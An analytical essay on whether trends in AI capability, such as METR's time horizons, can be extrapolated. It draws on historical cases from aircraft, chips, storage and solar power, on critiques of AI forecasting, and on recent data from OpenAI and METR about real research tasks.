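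That made faster aircraft expensive, but not impossible. In 1967 William Knight flew the X-15, a rocket plane, at 7,274 km/h, more than twice the present record, but his flight doesn't count towards it because another aircraft carried the X-15 into the air. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h with an engine that, like the Blackbird's, burned fuel in air. There was no customer for faster aircraft. The Blackbird was a spy plane, and the US Air Force retired it. Concorde, the fastest airliner on a regular route, flew at about 2,000 km/h until its airlines retired it in 2003. It had no successor, so passengers now cross the Atlantic more slowly than they could in 1980.

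The forecast also depends on which speed record is used. The exponential fitted to aircraft speeds doesn't reach 28,000 km/h, the speed of a spacecraft in low orbit, until about 1996, but Yuri Gagarin travelled at that speed in 1961. As a forecast of how fast people would travel, it was about 35 years late because rockets were a separate technology whose speeds rose faster. Those speeds levelled off too. Apollo crews returned from the Moon at nearly 40,000 km/h in 1969, and nobody has travelled much faster since.

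The land speed record followed a similar course. AI Impacts reports that wheel-driven cars held the record until 1963, when jet-powered vehicles took over and its growth rose from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year. The present record, 763 mph, dates from 1997. Anyone who extrapolated the faster rate would have been wrong within a few years.

This history gives critics a good argument against extending a trend for 60 years, but it is less useful for predicting when AI progress will stop. According to Astral Codex Ten, a smart engineer could have calculated the limit of the last engines, and a smart economist could have foreseen that no country would pay for the next ones. The engineer might have started with the heating formula. Nobody has an equation like it for AI, though predicting when the next systems will be too expensive to fund looks more feasible.

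### One industry, two trends

Computer chips provide examples of both a trend that stalled and one that continued. The encyclopedia article *Moore's Law* quotes Gordon Moore's original 1965 forecast. He observed that the number of components on the cheapest chips had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components by 1975. He called the rate beyond that "a bit more uncertain". Few of the people who later extended his trend were as careful about how far ahead they projected it.

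The number of transistors on a chip and its clock speed (how many steps it takes each second) both rose exponentially from the first microprocessor until 2004. The table extends both trends by 20 years. For 2024, it uses Intel's fastest desktop processor and one of the two chips in Nvidia's Blackwell processor.

| | Intel 4004 (1971) | Pentium 4 (2004) | Doubling time | Extended to 2024 | Actual in 2024 |
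|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 0.74 MHz | 3,800 MHz | 2.7 years | 670,000 MHz | 6,200 MHz |
| Transistors | 2,300 | 125 million | 2.1 years | 92 billion | 104 billion |

The Nvidia chip has several times the area of a Pentium 4, which makes the transistor forecast look better than it should. That forecast is still roughly right, while the clock-speed forecast is about 100 times too high.

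The reason is again heat. A chip's power consumption is approximately

P = C · V² · f

where C is the electrical capacitance that the chip charges and discharges, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. As engineers made transistors smaller, they could lower C and V and so raise f without overheating the chip. By about 2004 they could hardly lower the voltage any further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current. They could still make transistors smaller, though, and put more of them on each chip.

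Manufacturers used the additional transistors to build several processors into one chip. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, included this in a list of exponentially improving technologies in his November 2004 MIT Technology Review column, *The Other Exponentials*. Intel had just announced that it would add a second processor to its consumer chips. In retrospect, Intel was compensating for exponential growth in clock speed, which had just ended.

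The substitute worked well for jobs that can be divided into parts, such as graphics and training neural networks. Programs that must run one step at a time gained much less. In 2010, whether computers were still improving exponentially depended on the program. Measures of AI can diverge in the same way, as WeirdML and the others did in 2024.

People also use the word "exponential" too loosely for these comparisons to settle much. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives an example. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi had disputed claims that computing was growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied by comparing a computer he used in 1967, which cost several million dollars and carried out a quarter of a million instructions per second, with a later one that cost $2,000 and carried out a billion. Performance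 per dollar had improved several million times, but two computers are not enough to show that the growth was exponential, because many kinds of rising curve can pass through two points.

### How one S-curve takes over from another

Kurzweil's stronger argument, that successive S-curves can add up to an exponential, works under fairly simple conditions. Suppose a new generation of technology arrives every T years and each has a ceiling r times as high as the last. If every generation follows a logistic curve with an early doubling time of d, then all of them together give

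y(t) = … + K / (1 + 2^(−t/d)) + rK / (1 + 2^(−(t − T)/d)) + r²K / (1 + 2^(−(t − 2T)/d)) + …

Moving forward by T years turns each term into r times the term before it, so the total is multiplied by r:

y(t + T) = r · y(t)

The total therefore doubles every T / log₂ r years on average, with some fluctuation around the trend. Each generation must double faster than this in its early years to catch up with the total in time. If every generation raises the ceiling eightfold and a new one arrives each year, the long-run doubling time is four months, the faster of METR's two rates. If a new generation takes 18 months to arrive, the doubling time is six months, and if none arrives, growth stops at the last ceiling.

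Telecommunications is an example of a trend that continued through several changes of technology without a visible break. Engineers went from telegraph wires to optical fibre between 1840 and 2015. They measure progress by multiplying the data a link carries each second by the distance it covers, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no point in that period when this product jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend.

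The next technology can also be late. DSHR's Blog (2016) describes a 2008 roadmap in which the disk manufacturer Seagate planned to replace its recording method in 2009 with one that heats the disk while writing, and to replace that in 2013 with a third. Both new methods were still about as far away in 2016, when Seagate was planning to ship the heated disks "next year" and an industry roadmap had moved the third method to 2021.

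Like Kurzweil's argument, the formula assumes that new generations will keep arriving. There is very little evidence about how often they arrive in AI. Ge and colleagues identify one handover in the METR data, from larger base models to reasoning models. This shows that AI progress can continue through a change of method, but estimating T would require at least two intervals.

### Full iPods and heavy babies

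Brooks later became a prominent critic of extrapolation. He defines "the sin of exponentialism" as arguing that some process will follow a law like Moore's "when it is unwarranted to so argue" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). His best-known example is storage on portable devices, and he had once made the mistake himself.

In the 2004 column Brooks noted that $400 bought an iPod with 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003 and one with 20 gigabytes in 2004. If the capacity kept doubling every year, he wrote, people would carry 20 million gigabytes in their pockets in 20 years. Capacity was still exactly on the trend in September 2007, when Apple sold a 160-gigabyte iPod for $349. But in 2024 the Apple phone with the most storage held about 1,000 gigabytes, 20,000 times less than the forecast, and cost around four times as much as the old iPod.

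Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), which summarizes a later essay by Brooks, explains why. Storage on phones grew exponentially until it could hold a typical user's music and photos, then grew only slowly. Brooks had noted in the 2004 column that an iPod could hold the average listener's whole music collection, but he assumed that collections would grow to fill the space. Instead, people began to stream their music.

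In the same column, Brooks applied the same method to DNA sequencing, but this time the forecast was much too pessimistic rather than much too optimistic. Sequencing had cost $10 per base pair (one "letter" of the genetic code) in 1990, and when he wrote, the price was about to reach a penny. He calculated that at that rate, sequencing a complete human genome would cost $32,000 by 2020. By then laboratories could do it for less than $1,000, because new sequencing machines had appeared a few years after the column.

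The iPod comparison fits uses of AI that have a natural limit. A company that wants AI to answer routine emails gains little from a system that can also work alone for a month. But while anyone in 2004 could estimate how much music people owned, there is no comparable figure for how much intellectual work people want done. An employer who can hand over a day's work to AI would presumably like to hand over a week's. If demand does level off, it will more likely be because longer tasks cost too much or fail too often.

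Brooks extends at least one exponential trend himself. According to Wladawsky-Berger, he expects robots to need at least ten years after a successful laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each further nine (99.99%, then 99.999%). On this trend, the failure rate falls tenfold every decade, or halves about every three years. The disagreement is therefore about which exponentials people have good reason to extend, and Brooks trusts this one because of his long experience with robots. In the Econlib interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he also says that everything people have developed has limits, which is no doubt true but doesn't show where those limits are.

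Marcus's baby is an even simpler case. A newborn that weighs 7.7 pounds and doubles its weight every four months would pass a trillion pounds shortly after its twelfth birthday. The example works because everybody knows how large adults get. A baby's growth also departs from the exponential almost immediately. Babies typically weigh about three times their birth weight at age one, whereas doubling every four months would make it eight times. By contrast, METR's time horizons have doubled more than a dozen times since GPT-2, and nobody knows how capable AI can become.

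In the same essay, Marcus cites a joke that time horizons will one day be 580 times the age of the universe. Reaching that from 16 hours would take 52 doublings, while reaching one working month would take 3.4. The absurdity of the first forecast is no reason to doubt the second, just as knowing that a baby won't weigh a trillion pounds as a teenager is no reason to doubt that a four-month-old will gain another pound.

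Marcus also applies the comparison to a forecast that Anthropic's revenue will reach $2 trillion in 2030. The comparison fits somewhat better here, because revenue is limited by the output of the world economy, which economists can roughly measure. But $2 trillion is about 2% of that output, so this limit alone doesn't rule out the forecast.

### Forecasts that levelled off too early

Defenders of extrapolation have their own examples of failed forecasts, in which growth continued after forecasters expected it to level off. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares the solar projections in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* with what happened. In edition after edition, the agency expected yearly installations to stay near their current level or drop slightly, but they kept growing. The world installed roughly 17 gigawatts of solar panels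 in 2010 and about 600 in 2024, a doubling every 2.7 years. A 2010 forecast that installations would stay flat would have been too low by a factor of 35 by 2024.

Solar power grew because panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and lower prices brought in more buyers. The agency can answer that its figures are scenarios, which assume certain government policies, and that governments then supported solar power more than they had announced. That would excuse one bad projection, but many errors in the same direction suggest that the assumptions were wrong in a predictable way.

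The essay also cites the United Nations' projections of birth rates. In countries where these rates are falling, the UN has repeatedly projected that the decline was about to level off, but it has continued. Birth rates can't fall below zero, so the UN is certain to be right eventually. A critic of AI forecasts who predicts every year that progress will plateau is in much the same position.

Neither case shows that AI will keep improving at its present pace. Rising solar production visibly affected prices, and forecasters could have followed that effect from year to year. Astral Codex Ten also chose its examples because a predicted plateau failed to appear, just as critics choose aircraft because progress did level off. Comparing the two sets of examples therefore can't show which kind of forecasting error is more common.

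### How often trends jump

Extrapolation assumes that progress is fairly smooth as well as fast. AI Impacts tested this on 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. Its researchers first looked for inventions that might have caused sudden progress, then collected historical data on related measures. For each new data point, they calculated how far ahead of schedule it came:

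jump in years = (new value − last value) / past rate − years since the last value

Say a quantity had been rising by two a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than 100 years. Only 12 had a jump of more than 100 years from a clear earlier trend, and ten events caused all of these. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they regard the result as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Two of the trends concern AI. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in image recognition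 also had no such jump in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that started the present boom, won a major competition, though there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

Several of the largest jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough to compete with ships. The first that could was about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957. A missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel at around 7,000 knots, so the first one to cross was bound to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace thinks people who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

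A similar jump could happen with AI. If a business can use an AI system only when it finishes a whole project reliably, smooth progress on METR's chart could have little economic effect for years and then a large one within months. The trend would still be useful, but forecasters would also need to know where the threshold is.

A limit that experts derive from a respected theory can turn out to be wrong. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, at temperatures above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 and 1987, researchers discovered ceramics that superconduct above this limit, one of them above 90 kelvin, and the record temperature began to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41.

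The size of British warships grew faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. In 1858, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for some 40 years. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the faster-than-exponential curve. Whether something counts as a surprise therefore depends on which curve the forecaster had in mind.

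AI Impacts counted only sudden gains. A record can't go down, so a trend that stops produces no jump, only a long wait for the next record. Grace mentions some very long waits, including the nearly 4,000 years before anyone built something taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid. But the study doesn't report how many of the 38 trends stalled, or for how long, so it can't show whether AI forecasters should worry more about sudden gains or plateaus.

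AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump is also very coarse for a field that moves as fast as AI. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A single model that brought one year of progress at once would raise the horizon from 16 hours to 128, most of a working month, but would not have counted as a jump.

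## From measured tasks to general ability

If METR's time horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) in 2027 or 2028, an AI system could complete about half of the software projects that take a skilled person that long, provided that somebody has specified the result and a program can check it. General AI would also have to do the rest of what skilled people do, such as deciding which projects are worth a month of work. Critics can therefore accept the whole trend and still dispute that it leads to general AI, an objection that dates back to the first attempts at machine translation.

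### The monkey and the moon

In the 1950s researchers quickly wrote programs that replaced the words of one language with those of another, and many of them felt that a working translation system was close. Within ten years, five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on the research. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel later explained that the researchers had solved many problems in a short time, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed". He called the mistake the first-step fallacy, because people who have taken a first step tend to assume that the last one will be like it.

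The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended this criticism to AI as a whole in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which he wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, where dramatic early successes were followed by unexpected difficulties.

He first criticized Herbert Simon, a founder of the field. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics considered beautiful. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs. A year later Simon, Allen Newell, and J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". In October 1960 their chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in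 35 moves.

Dreyfus gives an example of a score improving without progress toward the goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to reproduce human thinking. Their Logic Theorist, which used rules of thumb to guide its search, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. A program by Hao Wang then proved all 52 in under five minutes without using rules of thumb. A chart of theorems proved would show rapid progress, but Wang's program did nothing to explain how people think.

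In 2012 Dreyfus compared the fallacy to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards landing on the moon. Each branch does bring the monkey closer to the moon, and a chart of its height could show a straight line until it reached the top of the tree. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the point in 2021 in a list of four fallacies that lead people to underestimate how hard AI is. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

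### The premise that carries the argument

Applied to METR's chart, the argument looks like this:

1. AI systems have improved steadily at well-specified tasks that a program can score.
2. General AI also requires abilities that such tasks don't test.
3. An obstacle of another kind, which present methods can't overcome, lies between the measured tasks and those abilities.
4. So the measured trend can continue without ever reaching general AI.

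Few people dispute the first two premises, so the argument depends on the third. Without it, the argument shows only that early success doesn't guarantee final success. That is true of every forecast based on experience and gives no reason to expect failure. We know the monkey will fail because trees end well short of the moon. A critic of AI forecasts needs a comparable fact about the methods that now produce the trend.

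*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that general AI needs deep scientific breakthroughs and that no evidence suggests they are close. This may be right, but the post simply asserts that the breakthroughs are necessary, which a defender of the extrapolation would deny.

Bar-Hillel argued that no program could translate "The box was in the pen" correctly, because choosing between a writing pen and a playpen takes knowledge of how big such things are. Dreyfus named three human abilities that he thought digital computers could not have: a background awareness of things outside the focus of attention, a sense of what is essential in a situation, and a tolerance for ambiguity. He concluded that further progress on tasks that need these abilities would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, for which the only model was the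 human brain.

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were right about the programs of their time, which never became good translators or general problem solvers. But today's language models, which run on digital computers, translate Bar-Hillel's sentence without difficulty. Though the obstacle took decades to overcome, it applied only to one method, and Dreyfus mistook it for a limit on all digital computers.

Whether the METR trend counts against an obstacle depends on what kind of obstacle it is. Say someone gives a 50% chance that one lies somewhere between one-minute tasks and month-long tasks, and considers it equally likely to lie anywhere in the 13.3 doublings between them. Models have since covered 9.9 of those doublings, up to 16 hours, and 3.4 remain. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of an obstacle ahead is now

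(0.5 · 3.4/13.3) / (0.5 + 0.5 · 3.4/13.3) ≈ 20%

This update assumes that the obstacle would have shown up on METR's chart. If it affects only tasks that no program can score, the models would have made the same progress on METR's tasks whether or not it existed, so the chance is still 50%.

The most plausible obstacle today is of the second kind. Witkin quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to reduce the need for "sensible value judgments". Tasks with automatic scoring are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning, so a chart of them may show AI progress where it is fastest. Marcus suspects that this explains much of Claude Mythos Preview's success.

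Defenders need a premise to get from month-long tasks to larger achievements. Benjamin Todd's premise, in *The most important graph in AI*, is that people can divide multi-year projects such as a PhD thesis into chunks of a few weeks or months. He argues that AI systems that can do tasks of several weeks will therefore probably manage such projects with a little human oversight.

The arithmetic depends on oversight. A year's project might consist of 12 month-long chunks, each with a 50% chance of success. If nobody notices a failed chunk until the end, the whole project succeeds about once in 4,000 attempts. If a manager recognizes every failure and has the chunk redone, and each new attempt has an independent 50% chance, the project succeeds but takes twice as much work on average. So Todd's premise works well for projects whose parts somebody can check along the way, but badly where a wrong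 choice in the second month only becomes visible in the eleventh. Someone also has to decide how to divide the work.

### What has changed since 1965

Defenders can point out that each program Dreyfus criticized did only one thing. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former champion of Connecticut, but improving it did not help anyone working on translation. Developers now train one model that translates, writes code, solves math problems and answers legal questions, and a better training method usually improves all of these. This weakens the comparison with the monkey, whose skill at climbing was no use for anything else.

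The improvement also extends beyond software. METR's *Featured Research* lists a comparison of nine benchmarks in scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, where time horizons generally grew at rates similar to the seven-month doubling in the original study. This is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems, because the software that steers a car and the model that writes code are different systems, and their horizons could grow equally fast without either benefiting from the other. All nine benchmarks also have answers or outcomes that somebody can score. *Where's my ten minute AGI* argues that jobs with short tasks remain unautomated mainly because time horizons are specific to their domain, and that nobody knows how far they carry over to work in general.

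A related reply is that scores on different benchmarks rise together, as they would if they all reflected some general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this, because one number per model couldn't reproduce the scores on many tests if the models' strengths were unrelated.

Time alone can produce such a correlation, however. Let a model's scores on two tests be T + a and T + b, where T rises with the release date and a and b vary independently from model to model. The correlation between the tests is then

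var(T) / (var(T) + var(a))

if a and b vary equally. When models from several years are compared, T might vary nine times as much as a, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among models released in the same month T is constant, and the correlation is zero. Two abilities with nothing in common except that companies worked on both would look almost like one. A better test is whether the models that lead on one benchmark also lead on others released at the same time, or whether training on one kind of task alone improves performance on the rest. Even a strong result would cover only abilities for which people have built benchmarks.

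Some abilities may also get worse while others improve. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought AI models no longer had. His judgment is based on impressions and user feedback, so it is hard to quantify. But if he is right, a model that scores near the top on benchmarks got worse at one of the abilities that matter most in an employee.

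Finally, defenders cite the obstacles that AI has already overcome. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. Simon also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, nobody can reasonably say that AI has yet to prove an important new theorem.

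This record is strong evidence against claims that computers will never do a particular task, but weaker support for forecasts that extend a curve. Computers came to play chess well through brute-force search and to translate well through neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and neither method was a moderate extrapolation of what Simon had in 1958. The last step was possible, but it took a different method and several decades. Chess and formal proofs are also the clearest examples of tasks whose results can be checked automatically, so success at them is little evidence about an obstacle that affects only tasks without such a check.

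### Tests on real and open-ended work

Researchers can test for that obstacle by checking how often work that passes a benchmark is good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and runs automatic tests on its fix. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which maintainers of such software judged fixes by recent AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, so by their standard an agent that passed every test would still succeed only about half the time.

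But METR adds that agents might meet the standard more often with more careful prompting or with feedback from people, which human programmers routinely get before their code is accepted. If the share of bad fixes stays at half, the rate of acceptable ones will grow as fast as the benchmark score.

Some tasks remain hard for AI even when they can be scored automatically. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of further progress for people and AI agents. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each started from a recent record with a budget of up to $10,000. The best two achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%,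 while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

METR calls the budget at which people and an AI achieve equal gains the "expenditure horizon". The AI is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. In this case the agents had a clear goal and an objective score, but the easy improvements had already been made. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle and that many weren't very original. So the difficulty of finding new ideas may be a separate obstacle from the lack of an objective score. METR's estimates of human costs were very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

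The agents look much stronger on bigger projects with a clear specification. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. The same report found them significantly weaker at challenges that require strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of how an opponent thinks.

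In its November 2026 update, METR tested judgment more directly. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

These results support the critics' second premise, since the same models do very well on coding tasks. They give much less support to the third. A score of zero useful designs can't show whether the designs are improving, because an expert might reject both a hopeless design and one that is nearly good enough. To find out whether judgment is an obstacle or merely a skill that lags behind, METR would need a finer scale and scores for both older and newer models.

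### OpenAI's research tasks

The best public evidence about growth on real work comes from OpenAI, which tracks how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own. By October 2026, the estimated success rate was 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Both rates had at least doubled since March.

The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those launching one, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports further rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

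The agents did better at communication than at infrastructure code, even though a program can test code more easily than it can judge a summary written for colleagues. One would expect the opposite if the lack of an automatic scorer were the main problem. People may judge summaries more leniently because a mediocre summary doesn't cause a crash. The tasks may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to scoring.

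Judgment about what to research still comes mostly from people. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's safety and post-training researchers credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another believed their own sense of which ideas deserve attention was still better than the agent's, but wasn't at all sure this would last. Infobae reports that Anthropic researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

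### Half of the afternoon's work, but only 16 minutes at 80%

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam gives 80% horizons that sound much less impressive: about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure comes from the same data from the company. He adjusted it upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

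An agent can succeed at almost half of its three-hour tasks and still need tasks as short as 16 minutes to reach 80%. This follows from the regression that METR uses. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range is 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is 5.7 hours, which is twice as long. In the October data, the log odds of success fell by 0.46 over that doubling, from −0.16 to −0.62. A straight line through these two points gives the October horizons in the table, and the same method gives the March horizons.

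| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so tasks must be much shorter to raise the rate from 50% to 80%. October's 50% horizon is about eight times as long as its 80% horizon. Figures from The Decoder imply a ratio of nearly 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's own tasks, so the pattern isn't limited to real work.

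This line is very rough. The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment and he had data for more task lengths. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 34% or 36% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes or 13. A change of one percentage point could therefore double the growth in the 80% horizon since March or erase it. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive because it is close to the lengths of the tasks OpenAI measured.

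Impossible tasks make the 80% horizon even more fragile. If a share u of all tasks is impossible for reasons unrelated to the model, and the model succeeds at the others with probability p(t), then

overall success = (1 − u) · p(t)

The next table applies this to a model with the same horizons as Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80%. The model's odds of success halve each time the length of a possible task doubles.

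| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 10% | 12.8 hours | 2 hours |
| 15% | 11.2 hours | 1 hour |
| 19% | 9.9 hours | 12 minutes |
| 20% | 9.6 hours | none |

The model is the same in every row. When a fifth of the tasks are impossible, it can't reach 80% even on the shortest ones, and its 50% horizon falls to 60% of its original length. Naam is therefore right to adjust for such tasks, but the result depends heavily on getting their number right. He writes that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

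An employer may still reasonably care about the 80% figure. Someone who hands over a task wants it done even if the instructions were ambiguous, and a good human employee would have asked for clarification. But the figure then measures how well the people, tools and AI work together, so better instructions could improve it without any change to the model.

### A constant gap and a widening one

Naam compares these figures with benchmark horizons that he projects from ECI scores, counting every five points as one doubling of the horizon. The gap is 33-fold (five doublings) for OpenAI, 41-fold for Google, and over 100-fold for the original AI 2027 scenario.

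How much damage this does to the forecast depends on whether the gap stays constant. Let g be the present gap, d₁ the doubling time on the benchmark and d₂ the doubling time on real work, both in months. After t months the gap is

g · 2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂)

If the doubling times are equal, the exponent is zero and the gap stays at g. The next table starts from a 33-fold gap and a real 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026, and assumes that the benchmark horizon keeps doubling every four months. Growing from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings.

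| Doubling time on real work | Gap after two years | Wait for a one-month horizon on real work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33-fold | 3 years |
| 7 months | about 200-fold | 5 years |
| 12 months | about 530-fold | 9 years |
| 19 months | about 880-fold | 15 years |

The benchmark trend is the wrong one to extend in every row except the first. A forecaster could still extend the trend on real work, but that trend has its own doubling time and covers only a few months.

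Naam believes that the gap is widening. He reports that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. The rough calculation above also shows slow growth at 80%, with a doubling time of 19 months. But at 50%, the same success rates imply a doubling time of five months, close to the faster rate on METR's chart. The case for a widening gap therefore depends on the 80% horizon, which is the less stable measure. It may still be the more relevant one, because agents that get better at long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones would need nearly as much supervision as before. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* notes that in OpenAI's September data, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour jobs.

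Much of the gap's size could come from a difference in whose work is measured. METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, while OpenAI measures the work of experts who know their own systems. Naam acknowledges that an expert may be as much as ten times faster, so a task that METR would time at ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. This difference in speed could account for 3.3 of the five doublings, and there is no reason for it to grow from month to month.

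Naam's comparison also has a weakness on the benchmark side. The 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of almost nine hours at 80% success, which is projected from ECI scores rather than measured. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a model with an 80% horizon of nine hours probably has a 50% horizon well above 16 hours. If a five-point gain in ECI less than doubles the horizon at these lengths, the projection increasingly overstates the true benchmark horizon, and the gap will seem to widen even if agents improve equally fast on benchmarks and real work. Because this widening would come from an error in the projection, it would not show whether benchmark progress carries over to real work.

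OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Between the beginning of 2026 and October, the work done by agents rose from half a workday to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, so researchers must have started to hand over work that they previously did themselves or didn't do at all. If the new tasks are harder or vaguer, the success rate understates the agents' progress. For example, if the model in the table of impossible tasks doubled its 50% horizon on possible tasks from 16 hours to 32 while the share of impossible tasks rose from 15% to 19%, its 80% horizon would fall from one hour to 24 minutes, even though the model had become much better. The bias could also go the other way, because researchers learn which tasks agents handle well and may give them more of those.

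Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't help decide between the two readings. OpenAI could test them fairly easily by keeping a few hundred of the tasks that its researchers delegated in March, with the original instructions, and giving them to each new model. Its staff would have to grade the results by the same standard every time. If the 80% horizon on those fixed tasks doubled every four or five months, the slow growth in Naam's figures would be due to changes in the tasks researchers delegate. If it took a year or more to double, METR's chart would be a poor guide to when AI can do even OpenAI's own research, let alone most intellectual work.

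## What forecasting research says about extending trends

Researchers have spent several decades checking how forecasts that extend trends turn out. In business and economic data, trends often fade sooner than a straight line would suggest, which critics of AI extrapolation can cite. Its defenders can cite technology costs, many of which have followed an exponential trend, falling at a fairly steady rate for decades.

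### Forecasting competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues published the first of the M-competitions in 1982. They took 1,001 real time series, mostly figures on sales, the economy and population. Of these, 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. They held back the last six values of each yearly series, eight of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. Each method was used to forecast these values from the rest of the series, so the competition was an out-of-sample test.

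Simple methods did surprisingly well. According to *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020), the best method overall was simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts a weighted average of past values and gives older values exponentially smaller weights. The name refers to these weights, not to exponential growth. Apart from seasonal ups and downs, the method forecasts no change.

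Averaging forecasts from several methods also helped. MOFC's *M1 competition* lists this among the main findings of 1982, and it held up later. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six teams that relied purely on machine learning in the fourth competition beat a benchmark that combined several methods.

A forecaster of AI could average several curves in the same way, but would probably gain less. Averaging works best when the methods have different errors. Moss's four curves for METR's time horizons all use the same AI models and tasks, so an error in the human completion times would affect all four.

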